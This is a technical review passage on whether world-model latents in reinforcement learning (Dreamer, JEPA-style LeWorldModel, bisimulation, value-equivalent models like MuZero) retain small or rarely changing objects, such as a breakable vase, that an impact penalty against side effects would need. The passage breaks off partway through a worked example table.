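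They then trained Dreamer with targets drawn at different sizes. When the target was less than about 5 pixels in diameter, the model represented its position poorly and the agent did not learn where to move the arm. A one-pixel target contributes as many numbers as the coordinates do, and performance with it was equally low. The agent's value network also predicted lower values. Dreamer still reconstructed the arm's position accurately, so it had not failed to learn positions in general.

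This is the most direct evidence that size matters. The target did not move during an episode, so Dreamer's memory should have helped the model represent it. The reward was the negative distance from the arm to the target, which should also have helped a model that learns from reward. A vase that is 3 pixels wide and has no effect on the reward would probably be harder to represent. However, the 5-pixel figure comes from one simulated arm and would probably change with the background, the contrast and the length of the latent.

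Morihira and colleagues found a similar weakness when they shrank the important objects in five control tasks to a few pixels. They cut the width of a pole to a twentieth, a ball to a twelfth and the Reacher target to a third. Their own agent, which has Dreamer's structure but no decoder, substantially outperformed DreamerV3 on these tasks, although the two had been roughly level on 20 standard ones. They attribute DreamerV3's weakness to reconstruction, which they say uses the latent's capacity on large backgrounds. But their agent also beat other agents without decoders, including TD-MPC2 and DreamerPro, so removing the decoder is evidently not enough. They attribute those agents' failure to random shifts of the training images, which can destroy small details.

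Atari games offer broader but less specific evidence. *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024) argues that models built on compact discrete latents can lose visual details that matter for control. It introduces DIAMOND, an agent trained in a world model that generates each frame by starting from noise and removing it step by step. After 100,000 steps in each game, DIAMOND's average score was 1.46, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. This was a record at the time for agents trained entirely inside a world model. The gain suggests that the missing details mattered, but a change of architecture does not isolate the effect of small objects as Ferraro and colleagues' experiment does. Predicting whole frames also leaves open what an impact penalty should be calculated on, since a penalty on the frames themselves would again penalise every trivial change.

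Researchers who build image generators have the same difficulty. Many generators first compress an image with a tokenizer, which is an autoencoder whose latent is a grid or sequence of small codes. *TokBench* (2025) tests tokenizers on text and human faces, especially small ones, because the tokenizer limits the quality of any image generated from its codes. *InsightTok* (2026) explains that the face test passes the original and rebuilt images through a face-recognition network and compares the results, grouping faces by size. A blurred face that adds little to the pixel error can therefore score badly if the person is no longer recognisable. A similar test for the vase could check whether a classifier can still tell from the rebuilt image if the vase is intact or broken.

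In many of these latents, each code covers one patch of the image. *TOGBench* (2026), a benchmark of tiny objects in aerial photographs, notes that an object less than about 8 pixels across may share its code with its surroundings. It adds that such objects contribute little to the training loss, so a model may draw them badly or leave them out while the rest of the scene looks realistic.

### Scenes that the training data rarely contain

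In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) ran a large test of how rarity affects a world model. They collected 427 hours of video from 210 simulated control tasks, held out 10 tasks, and trained a 350-million-parameter model that largely follows Dreamer 4, a successor to DreamerV3. Its tokenizer learns by reconstructing hidden parts of the image, and its latent has 4,096 numbers per frame. Hansen and Wang use "hallucination" for any prediction that looks plausible but differs from what happens, and they argue that it comes mainly from gaps in the training data.

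One of their examples involves only the encoder and decoder, before the model predicts anything. Given a maze it had never encountered, the tokenizer put the agent and the goal in the right places but drew the walls of a maze from its training data. An encoder trained only on intact vases might similarly map a broken vase to the latent of an intact one. The two states would then share a fiber, even though a person could easily tell the images apart.

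The tokenizer's overall accuracy also shows the gap. Its reconstructions scored 38.3 decibels on tasks from the training set and 17.3 on the 10 unseen tasks. Each drop of 10 decibels means ten times as much squared error, so the squared error on the unseen tasks was more than a hundred times as large. Hansen and Wang also mapped the full model's errors on four tasks and found them concentrated near the edges of the region that the training data covered.

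These results link errors to sparse data, but not to rare objects. An unseen task differs from the training data in its whole appearance, while a familiar room with one broken vase differs much less. The decibel score would also hardly reflect the vase's loss. If a model as accurate as Hansen and Wang's on familiar tasks erased the 9-pixel vase from 1 percent of frames, its average score would fall by less than 0.2 decibels. Hansen and Wang caution that they studied one size of model in simulation, without the noise and hidden objects of real robot data.

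They also tested ways to detect these errors without labels. One decodes a predicted latent into an image, encodes that image again, and measures how far the new latent is from the old. On unseen tasks this measure was almost four times as large as it was after further training on those tasks, so it responds to unfamiliar scenes. But it could still miss the broken vase. If the encoder represents the vase as an ordinary intact one, decoding and re-encoding will reproduce the same latent, and the measure will stay low. Comparing the decoded image with the camera's image would reveal the error, but only if the comparison gave enough weight to those 9 pixels.

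### Who has to name the vase

The most direct remedy is to give the object's pixels more weight in the loss. When Ferraro and colleagues gave the target a very high weight in Dreamer's loss, the model represented it and the agent learned the task. They didn't adopt this method because the best weight varies with the environment and would need tuning for each new scene. In the linear calculation, a weight multiplies the variance. A weight of 1.8 would be enough for the vase missing from 1 percent of frames, and a break in 0.1 percent of frames would need a weight of about 18, but no weight helps if the break never occurs in the data.

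Someone must also know in advance which pixels to favour. Ferraro and colleagues knew the target, and the weighted loss in *TOGBench* uses boxes drawn around the relevant objects. *InsightTok* aims to improve text and faces because people care about them. An engineer who could supply all these boxes, like one who could supply labels for damage, would have much less need for a general impact penalty.

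*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) found the weights automatically. It covered one patch of the image at a time, measured how much this changed the action of an existing controller, and gave the largest weights to the patches that changed it most. The goal was to verify that controller, so it made sense to give little weight to the parts of the image the controller ignored. When the goal is to avoid side effects, the same choice would be harmful, because a controller that drives straight through a vase does not react to it, so the vase would receive the lowest weight in the image.

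*Context Matters* (2025) comes closer to what an impact penalty needs. Its loss gives smaller objects larger weights, so nobody has to decide which objects are important. But it needs a mask showing which pixels belong to each object, and the system that produces the masks must find the vase and, after it breaks, the pieces. Training on the new loss from the start proved difficult, so the method starts with ordinary reconstruction and adds the object weights in a second stage. Weighting by size doesn't help with larger objects that rarely change.

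For rare changes, engineers can alter the data instead. Hansen and Wang sampled every task equally often during training. Previously, tasks with longer recordings had supplied more of the frames. Equal sampling raised reconstruction accuracy on the training tasks by 0.44 decibels and improved the model's longer predictions by 0.88 decibels, but reconstruction accuracy on the unseen tasks stayed at about 17 decibels. Equal sampling required only task labels, whereas sampling broken vases more often would require a person or a detector to find the frames that contain them. If the vase were missing from 10 percent of the sampled frames instead of 1 percent, its variance would rise from 0.022 to 0.20 and the model would keep it.

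Collecting new data has a larger effect. Hansen and Wang gathered 50 runs on each of 20 tasks, 10 of them unseen, and trained the model further. Even runs in which the agent did nothing raised reconstruction quality on the unseen tasks from 17 to about 35 decibels. But planning with that model scored only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, little better than the 0.12 for random actions, because idle runs show what a room looks like but not what happens when the robot bumps into things. When they instead chose runs in which the model's own signals predicted large errors, reconstruction reached 36 decibels and the planning score rose to 0.33. This method doesn't require anyone to specify that a vase matters, but the vase has to be broken during training, which is practical mainly in a simulator.

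Another approach adds a loss that trains the model to predict its own later embeddings, the encoder's internal descriptions of the image, as well as to reconstruct pixels. *Small Features Matter* (Ikram, Christ and colleagues, 2025) applies this to DreamerV3 and reports better world models and higher scores on Atari games and on control tasks with distracting backgrounds. The added loss needs no list of objects. But it was designed to capture information relevant to the task, and a better game score does not show whether the model also kept small things that the task does not involve. The model would learn little from this loss about a vase that never moves or breaks in the data.

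A longer latent seems the simplest remedy, and it requires no knowledge of the vase. It helps when the vase's variance is above the noise threshold but too many other patterns rank ahead of it. It does not help when the variance is below the threshold, because the extra numbers remain unused, as most did in Lucas and colleagues' high-noise experiment. *Does Visual Latent Quality Improve Dreamer-Style Model-Based RL?*, a Stanford course report by Chen, Li and Qian, concludes that Dreamer-style agents do not need a latent larger than a minimum size. This is weak evidence about side effects, since an agent can do its task well without representing the vase.

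Hansen and Wang's comparison with ready-made tokenizers suggests that broad training data matter more than the number of values used to encode each frame. The best ready-made tokenizer, from the video model Wan 2.1, used 4,096 numbers per frame, the same as their own, but had been trained on a far larger collection of images. It scored 36.6 decibels on the unseen tasks, against 17.3 for theirs before further training. Training data that broad very likely include images of broken dishes, so such an encoder would be a sensible starting point for a robot that has no experience of breaking them.

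Engineers can also lower the threshold by reducing β or the decoder noise. This lowers it for all objects alike. At a noise of 0.02, the latent would just retain the vase that is missing from 1 percent of frames. Retaining the break that appears in one frame in a thousand would require a noise below 0.0022, and at that level the latent would also have to store many changes that nobody cares about, such as faint shadows and reflections. Lucas and colleagues found that their digit models trained at very low noise kept every number in the latent in use, but fitted the data worse than those trained at σ² = 1, even after they readjusted the noise. An impact penalty calculated on such a latent would respond to the shadows as well as the vase. Because the KL term brings surviving changes to a similar scale, the penalty could penalise a passing shadow about as heavily as real damage.

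## Predicting latents instead of pixels

A model trained by reconstruction has to account for every pixel, including shadows, reflections and wallpaper patterns. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) has no decoder and is trained to predict the latent of the next image instead of the image itself. Its loss contains no pixel error, so a vase that covers only 9 pixels no longer counts for less because of its size. But the loss compares the prediction with the encoder's own output, so an object that the encoder omits adds nothing to the error.

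### One training step, and how it can go wrong

LeWorldModel, the model that plans with 192 numbers, learns from recordings of images and actions, without any reward. Maes and colleagues train it by repeating these steps:

1. The encoder turns two consecutive images into latents, z_t and z_{t+1}.
2. The predictor takes z_t, a few earlier latents and the action, and outputs a guess ẑ_{t+1}.
3. The prediction loss is the squared distance between the guess and the real latent, ‖ẑ_{t+1} − z_{t+1}‖².
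4. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor together to make this loss smaller.

If the encoder and predictor both output zeros for every image, the loss is exactly 0 but the latent is useless. This failure is called collapse. Some earlier designs avoid it by freezing an encoder already trained on other images. PLDM, an earlier model related to LeWorldModel, uses a loss with seven terms, which makes training unstable and hard to tune.

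LeWorldModel adds just one term, called SIGReg, with a weight of 0.1. To calculate it, the program projects a batch of latents onto 1,024 random directions, which reduces each latent to a single number per direction. For each direction, a statistical test measures how far the distribution of these numbers is from a standard bell curve, and SIGReg is the average of the results. If the encoder has collapsed, the numbers along each direction are all the same, so the penalty is large. By a theorem of Cramér and Wold, latents that match the bell curve along every possible direction must follow a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in all directions.

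SIGReg therefore makes the latents differ from one image to the next, but it doesn't constrain which differences they reflect. Variation from the wallpaper lowers the penalty just as well as variation from the vase.

### Who decides what counts as detail

The main argument for latent prediction is that much of an image is unpredictable and useless. Television static, for example, changes completely from frame to frame. A reconstruction loss rewards the model for encoding the static, while a latent-prediction loss penalises encoding it, because the predictor will always get the next frame wrong. The latents can also be short, which makes planning fast. LeWorldModel plans in under a second, up to 48 times faster than a model built on a large pretrained encoder.

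The training objective, not a person, determines which details are dropped. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) work out in *Predictive Closure* that, among the sets of features that fit in the latent, the objective favours the one whose present values carry the most information about its own next values. An unpredictable feature can still be kept if it helps to predict others. In their example, a traffic light changes at random but determines whether a cyclist will stop.

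To test this, Levy and colleagues built image sequences from two pictures and a two-colour light, and gave the encoder only three numbers to represent each image. One picture changed at each step, and the light sometimes determined which. The more often the light determined this, the better a probe could read its colour from the latent, although the light's next colour stayed random. In a second experiment, they strengthened the link between two pictures and found that the latent represented another, unrelated pair less well, even though that pair had not changed. So whether an encoder keeps information about the vase could depend on unrelated objects in the room. These are very small models of artificial scenes, and the researchers leave the size of the effect in large systems to later work.

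In this theory, a vase that stands in half of the rooms is easy to keep in the latents. It will almost certainly still be there in the next frame, so its presence carries nearly one bit of information about the future, however few pixels it covers. A break is also permanent, so a vase that is broken in one frame will be broken in the next. But if the vase is broken in only one frame in a thousand, its condition carries at most 0.011 bits, and if it never breaks in the data, its condition carries none. Rarity is therefore as much of a problem for latent prediction as it was for reconstruction.

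Maes and colleagues ran a test that gives some idea of what LeWorldModel treats as detail. In recordings from three environments, they either moved objects to random places or abruptly changed an object's colour, then measured how much the model's prediction error rose. The rise was statistically significant for the moved objects in every environment, but not for the changed colours. The test did not include anything like a vase breaking where it stands, which changes the vase's shape and appearance more than its position, so it is unclear whether that would raise the error significantly.

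### How the loss can be low with an object missing

SIGReg pushes each number in the latent towards a variance of 1. If such a number has a correlation of ρ with its value one frame later, the best linear prediction of that later value has a mean squared error of 1 − ρ². The error is about 0.002 for a slow variable with ρ = 0.999 and 0.098 for a faster one with ρ = 0.95. An encoder with room for only one of them gets a lower loss by keeping the slow one.

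A longer latent may not solve this. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) gives a formula that suggests why. It studies LeJEPA, the method from which LeWorldModel takes SIGReg. If a variable follows a bell curve and has correlation ρ between frames, the encoder can also calculate nonlinear functions of it, such as versions of its square and cube, that are uncorrelated with each other. The function of degree d has a correlation of ρ^d between frames. With ρ = 0.999, this stays above 0.95 up to degree 51, so an encoder could fill 51 numbers with functions of the slow variable before it gained anything by including the fast one.

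In principle SIGReg should prevent this, since it requires the numbers to be independent as well as uncorrelated, and functions of a single variable are not independent. But training satisfies SIGReg only approximately, and experiments show that encoders with more outputs than they need can fail to encode objects. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) tested encoders on images of three dots, one of which stood still while another moved with the agent's actions. The encoders had 512 outputs, and the dots had six coordinates in total. Two versions of latent prediction, which used different losses to prevent collapse, captured only the dot that stood still.

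Klindt and colleagues found something similar with a simulated two-jointed arm. They trained encoders on pairs of frames from an agent's own movements. When the frames were one step apart, the joints' angles had correlations of 1.000 and 0.999 between frames, and a linear probe explained 71 percent of the variance in the first joint's angle and none in the second's. When the frames were eight steps apart, the probe explained 80 and 78 percent. The researchers caution that these recordings violate several of their theory's assumptions, so the small difference in speed between the joints may not fully explain the result.

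Levy and colleagues list later cases of the same kind. One model encoded the slowly changing score in the game Pong and suppressed the ball. In another, most of the latent came to encode a small pattern that stayed fixed within each video.

This bias could help the latents capture a vase that stands still, as long as some recordings contain it and others do not. It makes them worse at capturing anything that moves quickly, including a falling vase. The vase also has to compete with everything else in the room that stays fixed, such as the furniture, lighting and wallpaper.

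### The two-ball study

*Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (Zhu, Penachio and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where LeWorldModel leaves out the one object the agent controls. A white ball bounces around a small square image by itself, and a red ball moves only when the agent pushes it. The agent has to bring the red ball to a target without hitting the white one.

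Zhu and colleagues trained the model with SIGReg and compared pairs of images. The distance between two latents correlated at 0.40 with how far the white ball had moved, and at about 0 with how far the red ball had moved. The latents were well spread out, so the encoder had not collapsed, but the team calls it lazy.

With a four-step plan, the red ball ended within a pixel of its target in only 1.1 percent of trials. Adding an auxiliary loss, which trains a small extra network to estimate the balls' positions from the latent, raised the success rate to 92.4 percent. The table gives results for one, three and six white balls. Its probe columns show the correlation between a ball's true position and a linear probe's estimate in the model without the auxiliary loss.

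| White balls | Probe, red ball | Probe, white balls | Planning success | Success with the position loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.997 | 1.1% | 92.4% |
| 3 | 0.24 | 0.91 | 2.7% | 81.2% |
| 6 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 1.9% | 67.2% |

The probes matter because a distance correlation near zero doesn't prove that an object is missing from the latents. On two standard robot-arm tasks, Reacher and Cube, the correlation was also close to zero, yet the model planned well and a linear probe could recover the cube's position almost perfectly. In the two-ball world, even a non-linear probe could not locate the red ball.

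A distance penalty on this latent would barely register anything the agent did, because the agent can only push the red ball and the latent mostly encodes the white one.

The result also counts against Levy and colleagues' suggestion that a model which receives the agent's actions should favour the things those actions affect, since the actions help to predict them. If that were true, it would help impact penalties a lot. But they tested the idea with extra pictures in place of actions, and they note that real actions remain to be tested. LeWorldModel does receive the agent's actions, and it lost the only ball they affect. One counterexample doesn't refute the idea, but it is enough reason for a designer not to rely on the idea.

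On standard tasks, the position loss made much less difference:

| Task | LeWorldModel | With the position loss |
|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 91.2% | 95.2% |
| Two Room | 84.0% | 86.0% |
| Reacher | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Cube | 66.4% | 70.0% |

Each figure comes from 250 trials, so the gaps are only 5 to 12 trials, and chance could explain much of them. LeWorldModel evidently keeps the information these tasks require. The two-ball world shows that its training doesn't guarantee this, though that world may be an unusually hard case.

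The remedy also requires someone to choose the objects. Zhu and colleagues took boxes around the objects from the simulator. They used every ball in the ball worlds, but only the objects that move in the four standard tasks. Under the second rule, a vase that stands still in all the recordings would not get a box. They also built a pipeline of pretrained vision models that finds and tracks objects without a list. It might pick up the vase, but they offer it as a demonstration and used the simulator's boxes in their main experiments.

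Even with a box around the vase, the latent might not record whether the vase is broken. In the Cube task, probes could read the cube's position but not its rotation, with or without the position loss. A plain cube looks the same after every quarter turn, so the image may not reveal the full angle. But a box gives only a position, a width and a height, and the shards of a broken vase can fill much the same box as the intact vase.

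### What a single frame cannot show

LeWorldModel's encoder reads one image at a time, and a sharp image shows where things are but not how fast they are moving. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Frozen in a Frame* that no encoder can capture velocity in a latent calculated from one such image, unless the positions already determine it. The reasoning is the same as for a vase hidden behind a sofa, which the encoder can't capture because the image doesn't show it.

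They confirmed this on the published versions of LeWorldModel for the same four standard tasks. Linear probes explained about 95 percent of the variance in position but did no better than chance on velocity. Probes given three consecutive latents also failed to recover velocity. This second failure does not follow from the proof, because a change in position over three frames reveals speed. It may be partly because objects in Push-T stop as soon as nothing pushes them, so they have little velocity to detect.

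An impact penalty has difficulty with damage that has started but not finished. A vase rolling towards the edge of a table and a vase lying still in the same place produce the same latent and so the same penalty. The robot that knocked the vase over would incur a penalty for the fall only after the vase broke, and only if the encoder represents the broken pieces.

This blind spot is easier to fix than a missing object. Zhang and colleagues add a second set of numbers, calculated from the differences between recent latents. When the agent had to stop at a goal, this reduced its final distance from the goal by 55 percent for a pendulum and 64 percent for a cart balancing a pole. However, they compared their method with a predictor that receives only one frame, whereas LeWorldModel's predictor receives three. In a simpler ball task, a three-frame predictor distinguished opposite velocities better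 than their method did. The proof also does not cover models with a memory, such as Dreamer. A designer could therefore calculate the penalty from several latents or from the memory, without having to specify objects such as the vase.

### Changing what the model has to predict

The engineer in the earlier example needed another sensor to tell a hot pan from a cold one that looked the same. In *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) show that adding the sensor may not be enough. They simulated a robot finger pushing identical-looking objects that differ in mass, drag and stiffness. Stiffness shows up mainly in how hard the object presses back on the finger. They trained several latent-prediction models that differed only in their inputs and prediction targets.

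When a model received touch readings only as an input, a linear probe on its latent explained none of the variance in stiffness. The probe explained 43 percent when the model had to predict future touch readings without receiving the current ones, and 50 percent when it received the current readings and predicted future ones. A network trained directly on the raw sensor data reached 78 percent. In recordings from real robots, what the latent captured also depended on what the model had to predict. By analogy, a robot with a microphone might need to predict sound before its latent would reflect the crash of a vase.

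How far ahead the model predicts also affects what the latent keeps. In one set of models that used only images, a probe explained 5 percent of the variance in the object's position when the model predicted one step ahead, and 90 percent when it also predicted 4 and 16 steps ahead. Reducing the weight on SIGReg from 0.1 to 0.02 raised the one-step model's figure to 85 percent. An object can therefore disappear from a latent because of a setting that the designer chose for stability. Longer predictions may also help the latent keep a vase's condition, which is the same 16 steps later while the robot has moved on, but Tan and colleagues did not test anything that breaks.

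They also found that a readable variable may not affect the model's predictions in the right way. One model had extra training targets that made drag almost perfectly readable, but it predicted that objects with more drag would slide further. A linear probe could only weakly recover drag from another model's latent, yet that model's predictions changed with drag almost exactly as they should. An auxiliary loss that makes the vase readable might therefore leave AUP's estimated values unchanged when the vase breaks.

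### A guarantee for Gaussian variables

Under certain conditions, latent prediction provably keeps every hidden variable of the world. Klindt and colleagues consider a world with N hidden variables that change independently. Each variable's statistics stay the same over time, and its next value is a function of its present value plus random noise. The camera image can scramble the variables in a complicated way. LeJEPA trains the encoder to make the latents of neighbouring frames as close as possible, while SIGReg keeps their distribution Gaussian.

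If the hidden variables are Gaussian and all have the same correlation ρ between frames, the loss can't fall below 2(1 − ρ)N. The encoder reaches this minimum only if its latent is a rotation of the true variables, in which case a linear probe can recover them perfectly. By the formula ρ^d above, any curved function of the variables is less predictable than the variables themselves, so it raises the loss. Klindt and colleagues also prove the converse, that within this class of worlds the guarantee holds only for Gaussian variables. In artificial tests with up to 2,048 variables, a linear probe recovered more than 99.9 percent of the variance.

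The theorem also assumes that the latent has N numbers. When Klindt and colleagues used a shorter latent, the encoder represented some variables well and the rest poorly. They leave open which ones it represents well.

Whether the vase is broken is a yes-or-no variable, so it isn't Gaussian and the guarantee does not apply. It also violates the other assumptions. A broken vase stays broken, so the share of broken vases rises over time, and whether the vase breaks depends on where the robot goes.

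If a latent is perfectly Gaussian, any weighted sum of its numbers follows a bell curve. A yes-or-no variable such as "broken" takes only the values 0 and 1, so no weighted sum can equal it. Even in the best case, where all the broken vases lie at one end of a direction, a weighted sum can explain at most 64 percent of the variance if half of the vases are broken, and only about 1 percent if one in a thousand is. A probe that applies a threshold could still classify every vase correctly, so the information is not necessarily lost. Engineers should therefore test yes-or-no variables with a classifier.

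The theorem doesn't guarantee this arrangement. The encoder could instead put the rare broken vases in a slice 0.0025 standard deviations wide through the middle of the bell curve, with intact ones on both sides. Breaking a vase might then move the latent by only about a thousandth of a standard deviation. A strong probe could still find the difference, but a distance penalty would be close to zero. Klindt and colleagues list variables that depend on each other, and other kinds of variables, as open questions.

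### Reconstruction on the same tasks

In Sobal and colleagues' three-dot test, a model trained by reconstruction captured both the still dot and the one the agent controlled. A model trained to infer the agent's action did the opposite of latent prediction, capturing the controlled dot and ignoring the still one. In this simple scene, reconstruction kept more of what an impact penalty would need than latent prediction did. Every dot adds to the pixel error whether or not it moves, and the scene had no large, complicated background to use up the latent's capacity.

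Models that don't reconstruct pixels may do better in busier scenes. MuDreamer is a version of Dreamer that predicts actions and future reward instead of pixels. According to *Dreamer-CDP* (2026), it performed about as well as Dreamer on Atari games and simulated control tasks, and better when the training images had natural backgrounds. This fits the argument that reconstruction wastes effort on unpredictable scenery, although MuDreamer's training signal also depends on reward.

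*Dreamer-CDP* keeps Dreamer's memory but trains the model to predict continuous latents. It compares this model with DreamerV3 and MuDreamer on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, with a million steps of play for each agent. The Crafter score gives more weight to discovering new achievements than to repeating old ones, so an agent would probably score badly if its latent lost the objects needed for those achievements. Like other game scores, it is weak evidence of whether the latent keeps objects that the task does not involve.

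Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that a latent is better when it keeps what its purpose requires and drops what interferes, and that keeping more information is not better in itself. By that standard, a latent good enough for prediction may still be unsuitable for control or for an impact penalty.

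## Selecting by reward or by control

Reconstruction and latent prediction leave out the vase because encoding other things in the room lowers their losses more. Some other objectives are meant to discard variables. Their designers decide what the latent is for, usually earning reward or controlling the robot, and choose a loss that the encoder can't lower by keeping anything else. This makes it easier to predict what the latent will leave out.

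### States with the same future rewards

Two states are bisimilar if they lead to the same rewards, now and later, whatever the agent does. The formal definition is recursive. For every action, both states must give the same immediate reward and lead, with the same probabilities, to the same groups of bisimilar states.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, turn this into a training method called Deep Bisimulation for Control. They use a distance in place of a yes-or-no test:

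d(sᵢ, sⱼ) = |rᵢ − rⱼ| + γ · W(next states of sᵢ, next states of sⱼ)

rᵢ and rⱼ are the rewards in the two states, and γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. W is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are, using d as the distance between individual states. Training adjusts the encoder until the distance between any two latents matches d, computed for the actions the agent takes.

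If two rooms differ only in whether the vase is broken, and neither the reward nor anything else in the room depends on the vase, then the rewards are equal and the first part of the formula is zero. The next states also differ only in the vase. If D is the largest distance between any two such rooms, the formula gives D ≤ γD, and since γ is below 1, D must be 0. A perfectly trained encoder therefore gives both rooms the same latent, even with a longer latent or more recordings of broken vases.

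The result changes if the shards get in the robot's way. Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 on reaching the far wall, and the shards delay it from step 3 to step 6. With γ = 0.9, the distance between the two rooms is 0.9³ + 0.9⁶, or 1.26, so their latents have to differ. But a room where a dropped box caused the same delay would be bisimilar to the room with the shards, and the two would share a latent.

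Zhang and colleagues prove that their representation also works for new rewards, provided these depend only on things that influenced the old one. They confirmed this by reusing an encoder trained on walking, unchanged, for standing and running. They add that it would not work for picking up objects, because an encoder trained for walking ignores them. An AUP auxiliary goal that involves the vase has the same problem, because the vase did not influence the old reward.

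Their driving experiment is more troubling. A simulated car earned reward for progress along a highway and lost reward for hard collisions and for steering. With the bisimulation encoder, it drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from pixels. The encoder gave similar latents to scenes with an obstacle on the right, whether the obstacle was a wall, a car or a truck. This is sensible for a reward that penalizes collisions only by their force, but people would mind the car hitting another car much more than hitting a wall.

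The method also needs a reward that varies. *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (2021) points out that in many real tasks the reward is nearly always zero or constant. If the reward never changed in the training data, the argument that gave D = 0 would apply to every pair of states, and the encoder could map the whole room to a single latent.

### Models that only have to predict values

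Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply a similar idea to the world model's predictions. Many planning methods repeat a calculation called a Bellman update. For a policy π and a function v that assigns a number to every state, the update is

T_π v(s) = average of [ r(s, a) + γ · v(s′) ]

where the policy chooses the action a, and s′ is the state that follows. A model is value equivalent to the real environment, for a given set of policies and functions, if its updates match the environment's for every policy and function in the set. It does not have to predict the right next state.

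A follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), uses only functions that give the value of some policy under the task reward. It proves that if none of these values depends on some part of the state, the model may predict anything for that part. A model in which the vase survives every collision is then as acceptable as an accurate one. Planning with the model still finds the best policy for the task, provided the model gets the values of all policies right.

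*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, the best-known system of this type. MuZero learns to predict rewards, values and its own choice of moves from a hidden state, and its training doesn't require that state to contain enough information to reconstruct the screen. Grimm and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence.

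Kim puts TD-MPC2, an agent for continuous control, in the same class. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes it as planning in a learned latent space without a pixel decoder. Kim's classification is only partly right, because Lutkus, Lindemann and Tu (2026), in *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, count TD-MPC2 among the methods that learn by predicting their own later latents. That part of its training could preserve information about a vase that the reward ignores, but it has all the weaknesses of latent prediction.

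A model trained on these objectives can leave out the vase, but it doesn't have to. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) used a decoder to turn MuZero's hidden states back into images. For Atari screens like those MuZero had recently trained on, the outlines of objects generally matched the original screens. For unfamiliar screens, many objects were blurry or missing, including the bricks in Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man. Bricks and ghosts strongly affect the score, so unfamiliarity probably explains these errors better than irrelevance does.

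*Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) tested three latent world models on control tasks and found that high reward did not imply faithful latent dynamics, particularly when the models learned from pixels. An engineer would therefore have to probe a model like MuZero to check whether it represents the vase. Adding a reconstruction loss might help. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) added one to MuZero and reports a more faithful model, with planning playing much the same role as before. But a small vase takes up few pixels and so contributes little to a pixel loss, which means the model may still leave it out.

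### The part of the room that holds most side effects

In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) sort everything an agent observes by whether the agent can control it and whether it affects the reward. They treat only information that is both controllable and relevant to the reward as useful, and train a world model to separate it from the rest. The table applies their scheme to the robot's room.

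| | Affects the reward | Does not affect the reward |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot can control it** | The robot's position; a chair that blocks its path | The vase; the rug; a family photograph on a low shelf |
| **Robot cannot control it** | An hourly electricity charge, shown on a wall display, that the designer subtracts from the reward | Clouds outside the window; a television |

The method keeps only the top left cell. It can drop the electricity charge because the charge doesn't depend on what the robot does, so it never changes which action is best. But the model would have to keep a timed door on the robot's route, because the door affects how the robot can move even though the robot cannot control it.

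Side effects fall mainly in the top right cell. A side effect is a change the agent causes, so the thing it changes must be controllable, and the task did not call for the change, so the reward usually ignores it. Shoving the chair into a wall and wearing out the robot's own wheels are exceptions, because the reward depends on the chair and the wheels. A penalty on the denoised latent could catch these.

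Removing the bottom right cell would help an impact penalty, since clouds and television pictures change all the time for reasons unrelated to the robot. But a reward-based objective can't separate them from the vase.

### Masks that say what matters

Some designers prefer to specify which parts of the image are relevant. In *Make the Pertinent Salient*, Kim, Lanier and colleagues (2024) changed Dreamer so that its decoder reconstructs only the pixels inside a mask. The mask comes from the simulator or from a segmentation model that they adapted with one to ten labelled images. With driving videos playing behind the robot as a distraction, ordinary Dreamer failed on all six locomotion and balancing tasks. With exact masks, the modified agent did about as well on most of them as Dreamer does without the videos. Its advantage over other methods was larger in tasks with small objects, such as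 pressing the button on a coffee machine, so a mask can solve the problem of small size for any object the designer includes in it.

The exception was Cheetah Run, in which a two-legged figure has to run as fast as it can. The mask covered the cheetah's body and left out the ground. The agent learned more slowly than Dreamer did without the videos, and adding the ground to the mask closed much of the gap. Kim and colleagues did not probe the latent for the ground, so the evidence that the model lost it is indirect. The ground affects how the cheetah runs and therefore its reward, which gave the model another reason to represent it. The model would not have that reason to represent the vase, which doesn't affect the reward.

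The segmentation model also often left parts of the body out of the masks by accident, and the decoder learned to leave them out too. Kim and colleagues reduced this problem with a second network that predicts the mask from the world model's own state. Where this network marks a pixel as relevant and the segmentation model does not, training ignores the error at that pixel. The average score on Cheetah Run was 619 with this correction and 486 without it. The correction works because the segmentation model usually gets the cheetah right. If the designer never includes the vase, both networks label it as background, so the correction does not restore it.

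Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not suit tasks where the relevant objects form an open set, such as the obstacles a car may meet. Side effects are also an open set. It might work better to invert the mask so that it hides only known distractions, such as the television, and the model reconstructs everything else. Overlooking a distraction would then add some noise to the latent, whereas overlooking a relevant object in the original scheme can make that object disappear from it.

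### Auxiliary goals as training targets

Value equivalence is defined relative to a chosen set of policies and functions, which a designer can enlarge. Grimm and colleagues prove that adding to this set can shrink the class of acceptable models but never enlarge it. If the set contains every policy and every function, only a perfect model is left, or none if the designer's network can't represent one.

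The numbers in this example are invented. The robot steps forward and breaks the vase. The immediate reward is 0, and γ = 0.9. The task function is 0.8 at the robot's new position, whether or not the vase is broken. The vase function is 0.9 for an intact vase and 0 for a broken one.

| What the model predicts | Update for the task function | Update for the vase function |
|---|---|---|
| The vase breaks (correct) | 0.72 | 0 |
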